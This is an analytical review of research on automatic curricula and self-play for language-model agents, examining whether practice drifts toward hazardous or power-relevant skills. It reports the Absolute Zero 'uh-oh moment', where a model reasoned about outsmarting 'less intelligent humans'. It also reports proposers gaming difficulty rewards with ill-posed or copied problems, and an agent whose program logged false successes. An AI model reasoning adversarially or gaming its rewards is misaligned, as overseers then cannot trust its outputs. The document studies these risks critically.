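Learning progress, novelty and regret are all calculated from an agent's own record, so they don't distinguish worthwhile tasks from pointless ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that spends forever arranging silverware in slightly different ways, because it can keep improving at each new arrangement. Most people would find this boring, and there is plenty of human writing about what people find boring or interesting. A language model trained on that writing can therefore judge which tasks seem worth trying, and either propose new ones or rank those on an existing list. What the agent practices then depends partly on the text the model was trained on and partly on how the designers word the prompt.

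### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to run an agent in Minecraft. The agent repeats this loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's situation, including its inventory, position and nearby blocks, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It proposes one new task, such as getting a wood log.
2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task. Its prompt includes the five saved programs that seem most relevant.
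3. The program runs in the game. If it fails, GPT-4 sees the error messages and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
4. Another instance of GPT-4 compares the agent's state with the task and decides whether it succeeded.
5. A successful program goes into a skill library. If all four attempts fail, the task joins the list of failures and GPT-4 proposes something else.

GPT-4's weights never change. The agent learns by adding skills to its library and updating its lists, and each skill is a program that a person can read.

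Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, each for 160 rounds of writing and running code. It collected 63 distinct items on average. AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 break the goal of exploring into subgoals, collected about 19. Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. Only one run produced a diamond tool, in round 102.

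The order of tasks mattered a great deal in Voyager. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with random draws from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the number of distinct items collected fell by 93%, which would leave four or five. The random version had suitable goals in an unsuitable order, so this result is stronger evidence that GPT-4 orders tasks well than that it chooses good items. A hand-written list of ten steps leading to a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's proposals. That comparison is less informative, because the list was meant to produce a single item and the score counted distinct items.

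Without the success check, the agent found 73% fewer items. The check could make mistakes, such as not counting spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. An error like that adds a task the agent can do to the list of failures, which affects what GPT-4 proposes later.

Voyager's library of saved programs remained useful in a new world. Starting there with no items, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. AutoGPT failed all four without the library. With it, AutoGPT made the compass in two of three attempts, and the pickaxe and the sword in one each. A saved program for a hazardous task could likewise help an agent that had never practiced that task.

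### What Voyager collected

The appendix to the Voyager paper lists the items from each run, but not the full sequence of tasks. Grouping the items by how players usually get them gives a rough picture of what the agent did.

| Usual source | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Animals and fish | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Monsters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Crafting, smelting or cooking | 33 | 31 | 36 |
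| **Total** | **63** | **58** | **67** |

The crafted items include seven swords, shields and pieces of armor in each of the first two runs and nine in the last, plus six or seven pickaxes, axes, shovels and hoes per run. None of the items is a building, although some, such as planks and scaffolding, are building materials.

These are counts of distinct items, so they can't be converted into shares of practice. An agent that killed fifty zombies would add one entry, rotten flesh, while an agent that cooked three kinds of meat once each would add three. Some items also have several sources. String can come from a spider or fishing, and an arrow from a skeleton or the crafting table.

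The only diamond tool on the lists is a sword. In Minecraft, a sword takes two diamonds, fewer than a pickaxe (three) but more than a shovel (one). One choice in one run is very little evidence of a preference for weapons.

### How much of the path was drift

The curriculum moved from wood toward iron and diamond, but most of that wasn't drift, because the designers had asked for it. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that the goal was to discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible, and to "become the best Minecraft player in the world". They also told it to look for rare resources, upgrade equipment with better materials, name any creatures the agent needed to kill, and suggest wearing better armor if the inventory had any.

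The prompt also barred tasks that began with building, placing, planting or trading, because the system read only text and couldn't reliably check the results. It told GPT-4 not to propose a shelter at night, since the agent was supposed to keep exploring. We therefore can't tell from the absence of buildings whether GPT-4 would have chosen to build.

According to *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), the original Voyager prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. Smyth and Suglia replaced the lines discouraging construction with encouragement to build, gave the system screenshots and switched to a newer model, GPT-4o. The resulting agent built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. In separate tests on assigned structures such as poles, walls and pyramids, 18 of 50 attempts succeeded, although the success check counted 20.

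The building experiment introduced the new prompt, the screenshots and the new model together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Smyth and Suglia also tested GPT-4o with and without screenshots while leaving the original prompt almost unchanged, but they measured how quickly those agents made pickaxes and how many items they found, not building. Still, the instruction to build is an obvious reason for the agent to have built things, so its turn toward construction isn't drift either.

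The original system also influenced the choice of tasks in less visible ways. GPT-4's prompt didn't include a list of nearby creatures until the agent had completed five tasks, or the agent's health until it had completed fifteen. If GPT-4 proposed more fights later in a run, the added information could be the cause. The agent also lost little by dying, because it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact. GPT-4 might propose safer tasks for an agent that lost its tools whenever it died.

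Minecraft's recipes, like Crafter's, push toward better pickaxes, but fewer items depend on swords. AutoGPT offers a rough comparison. The researchers told it to explore and get as many items as possible, without Voyager's instructions to upgrade equipment. Two of its runs produced iron pickaxes, but its item lists contain no swords, shields or armor. Voyager's weapons may therefore have come from its prompt, or they may have come from its greater success, because AutoGPT found far fewer items of any kind.

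GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate". Neither existed in the game, so these goals must have come from the model itself. GPT-4 was probably extending a familiar pattern, in which players make weapons and armor from each new metal. But the researchers give only these two examples and don't say how often GPT-4 made such proposals, so the examples don't establish that GPT-4 favors combat.

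A better test would give GPT-4 a neutral prompt and the same information throughout, then record every task it proposed. It would also help to change the recipes so that wool unlocked more items than iron. If GPT-4 still favored iron after learning the new rules, that preference would be coming from what it had read about Minecraft.

### Ranking tasks by interest

OMNI uses a language model to choose among tasks that already exist. It first gives each task $i$ a weight $w_i$ based on learning progress. The language model then looks at what the agent does well and labels the remaining tasks interesting or boring. A boring task keeps one thousandth of its weight, so the probability of choosing task $i$ is

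$$p_i = \frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_j m_j w_j},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all have the same learning progress. By itself, learning progress would give the interesting tasks $15/105$, or 14%, of the practice. With the labels, they get $15/15.09$, or 99.4%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter with three groups of tasks. The 15 interesting tasks involved gathering materials and making things. The 90 boring tasks required repeating something a set number of times, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 stood in for tasks far beyond the agent's ability, and the researchers counted every attempt at them as a failure. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task the system had selected. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded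 at least 20% of the time.

| Method | Interesting tasks learned | Interesting and boring tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% |

These medians imply that OMNI's agents learned roughly 68 boring tasks, compared with 46 for learning progress alone, even though OMNI almost never selected boring tasks. An agent that learns to make advanced tools has to collect several pieces of wood along the way, so it learns the repeated collection tasks without practicing them as goals. Similarly, giving a hazardous skill a tiny weight may not stop the agent from learning it if it is closely related to skills the agent does practice.

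Zhang and colleagues removed survival from the game to focus on gathering and crafting, and left out the tasks that depended on survival. The agents could still make swords but had no need to use them, so the test can't show drift toward fighting.

The labels also reveal less about human interests than the method's name suggests. OMNI stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", and in Crafter the model was GPT-3. Its prompt contained three worked examples, each of which labeled every listed task as interesting except the one the agent already did well and the numbered repeats of it. Making a stone sword got the same label as placing a furnace. GPT-3 needed only to continue this pattern, so the experiment can't show whether it would otherwise have rated swords as more interesting than furnaces. OMNI did almost as well with GPT-3 as with an oracle that the researchers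 built to judge interestingness, which confirms that GPT-3 could apply the researchers' distinction.

In another test, agents moved around a small grid of rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. There were 1,364 possible tasks, each made up of one to five instructions. OMNI's agents learned 8, compared with 4 for learning progress and 1 for uniform choice. This time GPT-4 judged the tasks, and it was told in the prompt that the skills should prepare the agent for new requests and other environments. That is close to a request for power-relevant skills, so if GPT-4 had favored opening doors over moving balls, it might have been following the prompt.

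### When the model writes the task or the world

In OMNI's final experiment, the agent acted in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed three tasks at a time and wrote the code that checked for success. GPT-4 received lists of what the agent could and couldn't do but no worked examples, so it was less constrained than GPT-3 was in Crafter.

In one published example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Two of the three tasks involve a knife, but the description of the agent's abilities also mentioned one, and slicing was one of the agent's 13 actions. Counting all knife-related tasks as hazardous would therefore mislabel ordinary cooking tasks.

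After a million steps, OMNI's agents had learned 13 tasks, meaning they succeeded more than 60% of the time. Agents that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks learned 2, and agents that chose random tasks uniformly learned none. The random tasks could require up to ten arrangements of the kitchen in sequence, and most were too hard. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing tasks the agent could feasibly do. Each method was also scored only on the tasks it had tried, so the agents were tested on different tasks.

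OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI, has language models write the code for the environment as well as the task. In the kitchen, GPT-4 had to work with 43 kinds of object, and none of them was a safe or a security camera. OMNI-EPIC removes that limit, so the goal space includes anything the model can describe and the simulator can represent. A model could invent a world with a lock to pick even if no engineer had listed lockpicking as a goal. The curriculum can therefore drift toward more kinds of skill, and the share of practice each kind gets is harder to measure because nobody has sorted the tasks beforehand.

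Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimizes for its ratings. For example, a task generator trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting might learn to describe dull tasks in exciting words. They suggest updating the model with human feedback. People could then correct its errors, but the curriculum would also depend on the interests of whoever gives the feedback.

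### Formulas and skill profiles

By 2026, designers had begun to combine a model's opinions with explicit accounts of what an agent already knew. One agent that works in its user's browser, files and terminal can practice when it is idle. It sorts its skills into categories, such as web automation and data processing, and scores each possible exercise as

$$S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I.$$

Breadth, $B$, favors categories with few skills, and depth, $D$, favors skills the agent often uses. A language model estimates the exercise's utility, $U$, and how innovative it is, $I$. If a category has $n$ skills and the average category has $\bar n$, then

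$$B = 10 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n}{\bar n + 1}\right).$$

Suppose the average category has four skills. An exercise in password recovery, where the agent has no skills, gets 10 for breadth and 0 for depth. If the model gives it 6 for utility and 7 for innovation, its total is 6.2. An exercise that improves the agent's most-used spreadsheet skill, in a category with five skills, might get 0 for breadth, 9.5 for depth, 8 for utility and 2 for innovation. Its total would be 4.7, so the agent would choose password recovery even though the model rated it lower for utility.

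This formula favors any empty category, including hazardous ones, rather than password recovery in particular, and the advantage shrinks as the category fills up. Depth has the opposite effect, since a skill that the agent uses often gets more practice, which may lead the agent to use it even more. The system also adjusts the four weights after seeing which skills prove useful, though its designers say they don't yet have enough long-term data to show that this works. They require each plan to cover at least four categories, which prevents the agent from concentrating on one but doesn't determine which four it chooses.

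Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice Next?*, leave the choice to a statistical model. A language model carries out household or shopping tasks from a fixed list, and another turns its experiences into reusable advice. The selector sees only whether each attempt succeeded. From these results it estimates four hidden skills, $s_1$ to $s_4$, each between 0 and 1. It assumes that the probability of success on a task is

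$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot s - d)}},$$

where $a$ describes how much the task relies on each skill and $d$ is its difficulty. This lets the selector distinguish a weak agent from a hard task.

The selector then predicts how much each task would raise its estimate of each skill, and gives more weight to gains in weak skills. The weight on skill $k$ is proportional to $e^{(1-s_k)/0.1}$, so a skill estimated at 0.5 gets about 20 times as much weight as one estimated at 0.8. Tasks whose effects are uncertain get a small bonus. Every 50 rounds, the selector discards the observations it uses to predict progress, because a task that was useful earlier may now produce little progress.

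The researchers tried this with three ways of storing advice, on household tasks and on shopping tasks. In all six combinations, agents that used the selector did better on unseen tasks, on average, than agents that practiced tasks in random order. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 13.2 percentage points for household tasks and from 0.9 to 3.1 for shopping. In the best case, household success rose from 26% to 39%. The smallest household gain is less convincing, because the results for random practice varied by about 5 points from run to run and there were only three runs.

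*What to Practice Next?* reports how often agents succeeded at each type of household task, but not how often they practiced each type. In one setup, success at simple pick-up tasks rose from 47% to 60% while success at cooling objects fell from 59% to 52%. The agent may have neglected cooling, or its new advice may have interfered with a skill it was still practicing.

A selector that favors weak skills could steer an agent that usually refuses hazardous tasks toward practicing them, because it would record the refusals as failures and might assign those tasks to fill the gap. This could happen only if the list included hazardous tasks and the selector predicted some progress from practice. The hidden skills are also unnamed, so an engineer who saw one rising would still have to work out what it was.

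### What human text makes interesting

The tasks a language model rates as interesting probably reflect what people write about more than what they spend their time doing. A newspaper may report a burglary, but not the thousands of doors that stayed locked that night. Stories focus on fights, escapes and conspiracies. A model trained only on such text might rate picking a lock as more interesting than oiling one.

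Companies also train their models to decline harmful requests, which could have the opposite effect. A model might call a hazardous task uninteresting, or leave it off its list, because it has learned not to encourage such tasks. Which effect is stronger could depend on how the task is worded. A model could easily rate "break into this computer" and "find out why this login check fails" differently, even when both describe the same exercise.

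A stronger reason to expect language models to favor power-relevant skills is that they learn from human writing. People tend to value abilities that open up further possibilities, such as reading, programming or earning money, and they write a lot of advice about acquiring them. Designers also ask for such abilities when they tell a model to choose tasks that are worth learning or that will help with later ones. A language model can recognize that a key is useful before the agent has opened any doors, which a measure of learning progress can't do. Voyager made pickaxes early, which fits this account, but its prompt and Minecraft's recipes would explain that equally well.

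None of these experiments compared how interesting models rate hazardous tasks with how interesting they rate harmless ones. A direct test could use pairs of tasks that match in difficulty and novelty, such as writing a program that finds weak passwords and writing one that finds spelling mistakes. Researchers would ask several models which task an agent should practice next, vary the wording, and repeat the test with models that haven't been through safety training. They would also need to record refusals separately from low ratings. Both keep a task out of the curriculum, but a model that refuses to recommend a task it would otherwise rate highly may recommend it when the request is worded differently.

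## Language models that write their own training problems

GPT-4 picked Voyager's tasks, but its weights never changed, so only new information in the prompt could alter what it proposed. In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them, and both are often the same language model with different prompts. Training also changes the proposer, so the problems it writes can change even if nobody edits the prompt.

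### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models in this way without any human-written problems. All the problems concern short Python programs. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that it turns [1, 2, 3] into 12. The system can make three kinds of problem out of it:

| Kind | What the solver sees | What it must produce |
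|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3] | 12 |
| Abduction | The program and 12 | Any list that gives 12, such as [6] |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a hint in words | A program that also works on hidden inputs |

Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, then writes a new program and an input. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, gives two different results or uses a banned module. For induction, the proposer receives an existing program and writes inputs and a hint for it. The solver then attempts the problems, Python checks its answers, and a training step makes high-scoring problems and correct answers more likely.

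These systems reward the solver for answers that pass a check, but they choose the problems themselves. Nobody scores the problems for usefulness or asks for one subject over another.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks. Rewarding the proposer as well as the solver made a fairly small difference. On a related model, the full system gained 7.0 points overall, while a version that rewarded only the solver gained 5.6.

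### Rewarding difficulty

To score a problem, Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt it eight times. If $v$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v = 0 \text{ or } v = 1, \\ 1 - v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Mastered and impossible problems receive no reward, much as they do under learning progress. The formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts, although the paper describes problems of moderate difficulty as receiving the most.

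Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, use a score that does peak in the middle, $1 - 2|v - 0.5|$.

| Success rate $v$ | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both are intrinsic rewards, and neither takes any account of what a problem is for.

Absolute Zero, though, greatly restricts what the proposer can choose. Every training batch contains equal numbers of deduction, abduction and induction problems, so practice can't drift from one kind to another. It also bans certain modules, including those for starting other programs and for hashing passwords, and the prompt rules out reading files or using the network. If the proposer never wrote a hacking exercise, that would be little evidence of what it would write without these limits.

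Within the limits, the problems became more complex and more varied over training, by two measures each, although none of the four measures was part of the reward. The designers had asked for complexity in their prompt, which describes the problem as an I.Q. test and suggests ingredients such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming. But the prompt stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't explain the rise by itself. A reward for difficulty could have caused it, or the model could have followed the same instructions more fully as it became a better programmer. Tracking the four measures in the version with no reward for the proposer would help separate these explanations.

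### Problems that only look hard

A success rate of one half can mean that a problem is challenging, or that the solver is guessing. Suppose a program scrambles its input thoroughly and then returns either 0 or 1. Running it in Python confirms that it is valid and deterministic. The solver can't follow the scrambling, so it guesses and is right about half the time. The problem earns about 0.5 under the first formula and close to the maximum under the second, but practicing it teaches almost nothing.

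Huang and colleagues warn that a proposer trained only on their difficulty score often learns to write ill-posed or unsolvable problems. Such problems are easy to write by accident in their setting, which trains models to use software tools. For example, a request might ask for a table "for a few friends" when the hidden reference answer is four people. If the solver picks four in half its attempts, the request gets a perfect score despite its vague wording.

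Their remedy is to reward a problem only if it passes several checks. It must have the right format, pass tests written for that type of problem, and have a reference answer that matches the solver's most common answer over ten attempts. The restaurant request could still pass, because the solver starts as a copy of the proposer and may favor the same guess. The last check also rejects good problems when the solver's most common answer is wrong.

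There is fairly strong evidence that models write unusable problems. For one 8-billion-parameter model, self-play without guidance raised the average tool-use score only from 20.7% to 20.8%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to write valid problems. With guidance, it reached 63.6%. Unguided self-play also failed to produce valid logic puzzles, so the researchers couldn't use it as a comparison on that task. But if a model can't write valid problems before training, its failure doesn't show that it learned to exploit the reward. To show that the reward causes ill-posed problems, researchers would need to count them before and after training without checks.

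*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems, such as how many chairs and tables a workshop should make to earn the most money. The proposer writes each problem as a description in words, a mathematical formulation and code that solves it. If it leaves out the limit on wood, the workshop can earn an infinite amount, so the problem has no answer. Standard optimization software detects this, and the proposer gets no reward. For valid problems, Jiang and colleagues reward structure instead of relying directly on the success rate. Limits that interact raise the score and duplicate limits lower it, so the proposer can't make a problem look harder by listing the same limit on wood twenty times.

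The researchers adjust the structure they reward during training, using problems that are moderately difficult for the solver. They report that this worked better than a reward based on the success rate. However, optimization software reads only the formulation, so it can't detect whether the description in words leaves out a limit the solver needs to know.

### Retreating to the familiar

A proposer can also write problems that are valid but too similar. In a review of this research, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn that proposers tend to write clean, familiar tasks that resemble their training text and neglect rarer, more demanding material, such as subtle metaphors or unusual paradoxes. The warning draws on earlier work and concerns subjects like creative writing, where no program can check the answers.

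In their own experiment, they had several models write 1,000 requests each and calculated each set's Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of request it contains. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. Human-written examples usually raised the score, to as much as 29.1 with the best way of using them. The models weren't training on what they wrote, so these scores only suggest how varied a curriculum might be at the start and don't measure how it drifts.

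Yu and colleagues also show that gains from self-training can fade. One mathematics model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% over three rounds, but further rounds added little or made it worse. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulated in the answers the model generated for its own training, so it is weak evidence that a proposer had run out of new problems.

The evidence from self-play is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that variety increased, but they had told the proposer to write something unlike the examples in its prompt. They drew those examples at random from everything it had written so far. When they favored recent examples instead, they saw signs of collapse. In another trial, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, and it often returned the old program's result unchanged.

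Huang and colleagues found that unguided problems clustered in a few narrow semantic areas. Their guided system keeps a library of skills, each containing instructions, examples and checks for one type of problem. Half the training problems are based on these skills, and the model that writes problems produces the rest without them. After each round, the system turns successful new problems into skills and retires skills whose problems have become too easy.

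The skill-guided problems had an average success rate of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for problems from unguided self-play and 0.75 for the half of the guided system's problems that its proposer wrote without skills. Huang and colleagues conclude that skills keep problems closer to the ideal difficulty. But they describe these figures as averages over accepted problems, and elsewhere state that the system accepted only problems with success rates between 0.25 and 0.75. An average of 0.75 would then require every problem written without skills in the guided system to have a success rate of exactly 0.75, so the figures are hard to interpret.

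The way the system picks skills could cause a drift of its own. It rates each skill by

$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac14 b + \tfrac14 c,$$

where $a$ is the share of its problems that pass the validity tests, $b$ the share where the solver's most common answer matches the reference, and $c$ the share with suitable difficulty. Suppose form-filling problems have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, while problems about vague customer complaints have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Form-filling gets 0.775 and complaints get 0.35, so apart from a temporary bonus for rarely used skills, the system will choose form-filling more than twice as often. Practice moves toward whatever is easy to check, which could again favor hazardous skills such as cracking passwords.

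Huang and colleagues calculate each skill's share of the accepted problems, which is close to the measure needed to study drift. They condense these shares into an effective number of skills, $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share for skill $j$. This number is 10 when ten skills are equally common, and close to 1 when one of the ten supplies nearly all the problems. After five rounds, 86 skills were in use and the effective number was 46. That is good evidence of breadth, but the number would have been the same if practice had moved from calendars to passwords while staying equally spread out.

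### A remark about outsmarting humans

At step 132 of an Absolute Zero training run, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote a passage of reasoning that Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". It called for a ludicrously convoluted Python function whose output would be very hard to work out, with the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage is a plan for writing a problem, so it came from the model in its role as proposer, although Yu and colleagues present it as an example of how a solver's reasoning can go wrong.

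The passage shows that a model can produce hostile-sounding reasoning while training on harmless puzzles, without anyone asking for hostility. It doesn't show that the model chose a hazardous problem. The model planned a confusing function, as the prompt had requested, and the paper doesn't include the resulting program. According to the prompt, a "test subject" would also have to solve the puzzle, so some of the talk of outsmarting may restate the assignment more dramatically.

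A single passage can't establish drift either. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages from the Llama model, but they don't say how many there were among all its outputs, or whether the model wrote such things before training. Researchers could find out by giving the same prompts to the untrained model and to copies saved at intervals during training. They would need to count hostile remarks separately from hazardous problems, because a model might make hostile remarks while writing ordinary puzzles, or write a password cracker without comment. They would also need safety tests to learn how the trained model responds to harmful requests from users.

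### Aiming the proposer at reference problems

A solver can learn very different things from two equally difficult problems. The most direct way to measure this is to train a copy of the solver on each problem and test the copy, but that takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an estimate that needs less.

For any problem with a known solution, one can calculate a gradient, which describes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on that solution. This gives the direction in which training on the problem would push the weights. The method calculates this direction for the proposed problem, $g$, and for a set of reference problems, $g_{\text{ref}}$, and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them:

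$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the reference problems would raise the first and leave the second unchanged. A proposed problem that would do the same scores 1. One that would raise both equally scores 0.71, one that would raise only the second scores 0, and one that would lower only the first scores −1. The proposer can earn this reward only with problems that the solver solves in some attempts but not others.

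In the coding experiment, the reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems with correct solutions. The set stayed the same throughout, but the researchers recalculated its direction as the model changed. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver still practiced only on code. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Reward for the proposer | Coding | Mathematics |
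|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver is rewarded) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Alignment with the reference set | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Aligning the proposer with the reference set added 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, compared with rewarding it for difficulty. The mathematics result is less certain because the three alignment runs varied by almost 3 points. Alignment also takes longer per step. When the researchers gave both methods about the same computing time, its advantage shrank to 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

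This reward isn't purely intrinsic, because people picked the reference problems and the proposer earns more for problems that would improve the solver in the ways those people wanted. But the experiment suggests that a small reference set can influence a curriculum without anyone labeling each proposed problem.

A second experiment, on proving theorems, shows how a proposer can exploit the reference. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference direction came from the proof of that same theorem, so the easiest way to match the direction was to write the theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies. In an earlier round that the researchers examined, 77.5% were exact copies except for the names, in the way that "$y + 0 = y$" copies "$x + 0 = x$".

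Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor largely stopped the system from writing close copies, which stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onward. A new theorem that shares 90% of its wording with the original keeps a tenth of its score. With this factor, the system needed 40% less computing time to prove as many theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward. After 150 rounds, though, the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323, and each method was run only once. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the alignment also contributed.

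*CompassPlay* measures accuracy and copying but doesn't sort the proposed problems by subject. A reference set of ordinary mathematics might not keep out hazardous problems. Codebreaking relies on arithmetic with remainders, so a cipher-breaking exercise could push the solver in much the same direction as a school problem about remainders and earn much the same reward.

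## What language agents do when given no task

A proposer in self-play is still assigned the task of writing problems. Researchers have also run language-model agents with no task to see what they do. These agents receive no reward and their weights don't change, so their choices must come from the model, the prompt, the environment or their own notes.

### Thirty hours on an island

The most detailed record comes from *Is this machine playing?*, a study by MIT researchers. They connected Claude Code, a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island has flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads a text list of objects and their positions, and it can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

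Each run starts with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stops, a program tells it to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, the program clears the agent's working context and restores the island to its original state. The agent keeps only its files: a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written. Thirteen agents each ran for thirty hours from the same starting point.

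Agent 9 failed to climb the Spire in its first hour but succeeded in its second by standing on the rock and a stack of cubes. It found that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes, and used 31 cubes to spell its name. It accidentally threw the ring into the ocean and built a stone heart in memory of the ring. Later it tried basketball, with the ring as a hoop, and bowling, with the rock as the ball. From the fifteenth hour on, it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, including a sundial, a star and several constellations.

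The others developed differently. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its last. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform, but made a new ground figure in every hour from the second to the thirtieth, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, replying with a single dot when asked to continue.

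A language model divided each run into stretches of at least five minutes and labeled the activity in each. This comes close to recording how each agent divided its practice among activities. By that standard, agent 9 drifted, moving unprompted from climbing and experiments toward decoration. But the thirteen timelines differ markedly, so agent 9's path doesn't establish a general trend.

The study argues that much of this behavior meets the usual criteria for play, such as following self-made rules, repeating activities with variations and not being strongly attached to goals. For example, Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction, worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks back before they flew, and canceled its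 record. It then completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. If a reward had depended on the program's own success check, the fifty false cycles would have scored higher than the ten real ones.

### Removing the curious persona

The main runs included a file named SOUL.md, which describes the agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. An agent that explores after reading this is partly doing what its designers suggested. The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the file and cut their own additions to the system prompt to little more than the locations of the workspace and the world. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

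This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't need the persona to come up with varied things to do, but weaker evidence about drift. The comparison checked which activities from a fixed list each agent had recorded in its memory, so an agent that bowled once counted the same as one that bowled all day. The persona could have changed how much time agents spent on each activity without changing this result. With only five runs, a moderate difference would also be easy to miss.

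Other instructions stayed in place. The message to continue discouraged the agents from stopping. The memory file came with a template that told them to record techniques, mark each claim as verified or as a hypothesis, and note what would confirm or refute it. That template gives an agent a reason to run physics experiments even if it isn't told to be curious. The researchers didn't test agents with a memory file that lacked the template.

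Another ten agents, this time with the persona, ran on other models, five on GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex assistant and five on Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported making a ground pattern, and one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. A language model that searched all the records for playful episodes found about 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5.

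The persona was therefore neither necessary for a wide range of activities nor enough to produce one. The underlying model probably matters more, although the researchers changed the model and the assistant software together. Differences among Claude models also suggest that the model matters. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign of play as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

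### What the practice taught

To find out whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave each of the thirteen a goal and one hour in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with thirteen others that had the same model but empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two (most: 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (most: 6) |
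| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

Since the weights were identical, the advantage had to come from the files. The researchers confirmed this by deleting every mention of making cubes with the rock from agent 2's memory and testing it five more times on each goal. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more requires that technique. Without its notes, agent 2 went from six towers to two on average, while its other three scores stayed the same. The deletion took away agent 2's head start but left it able to learn the technique again, since an agent with no experience discovered it during its own one-hour test and finished five towers.

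Some notes did harm. Agent 7 had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. Deleting this false note made its tallest tower significantly taller. Agent 12 had written that jumping barely lifts the body, labeled the claim "verified", and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. That advice probably explains why it spent so many hours making ground figures. A mistaken note can redirect a curriculum even when the model, the world and the designers' instructions stay the same.

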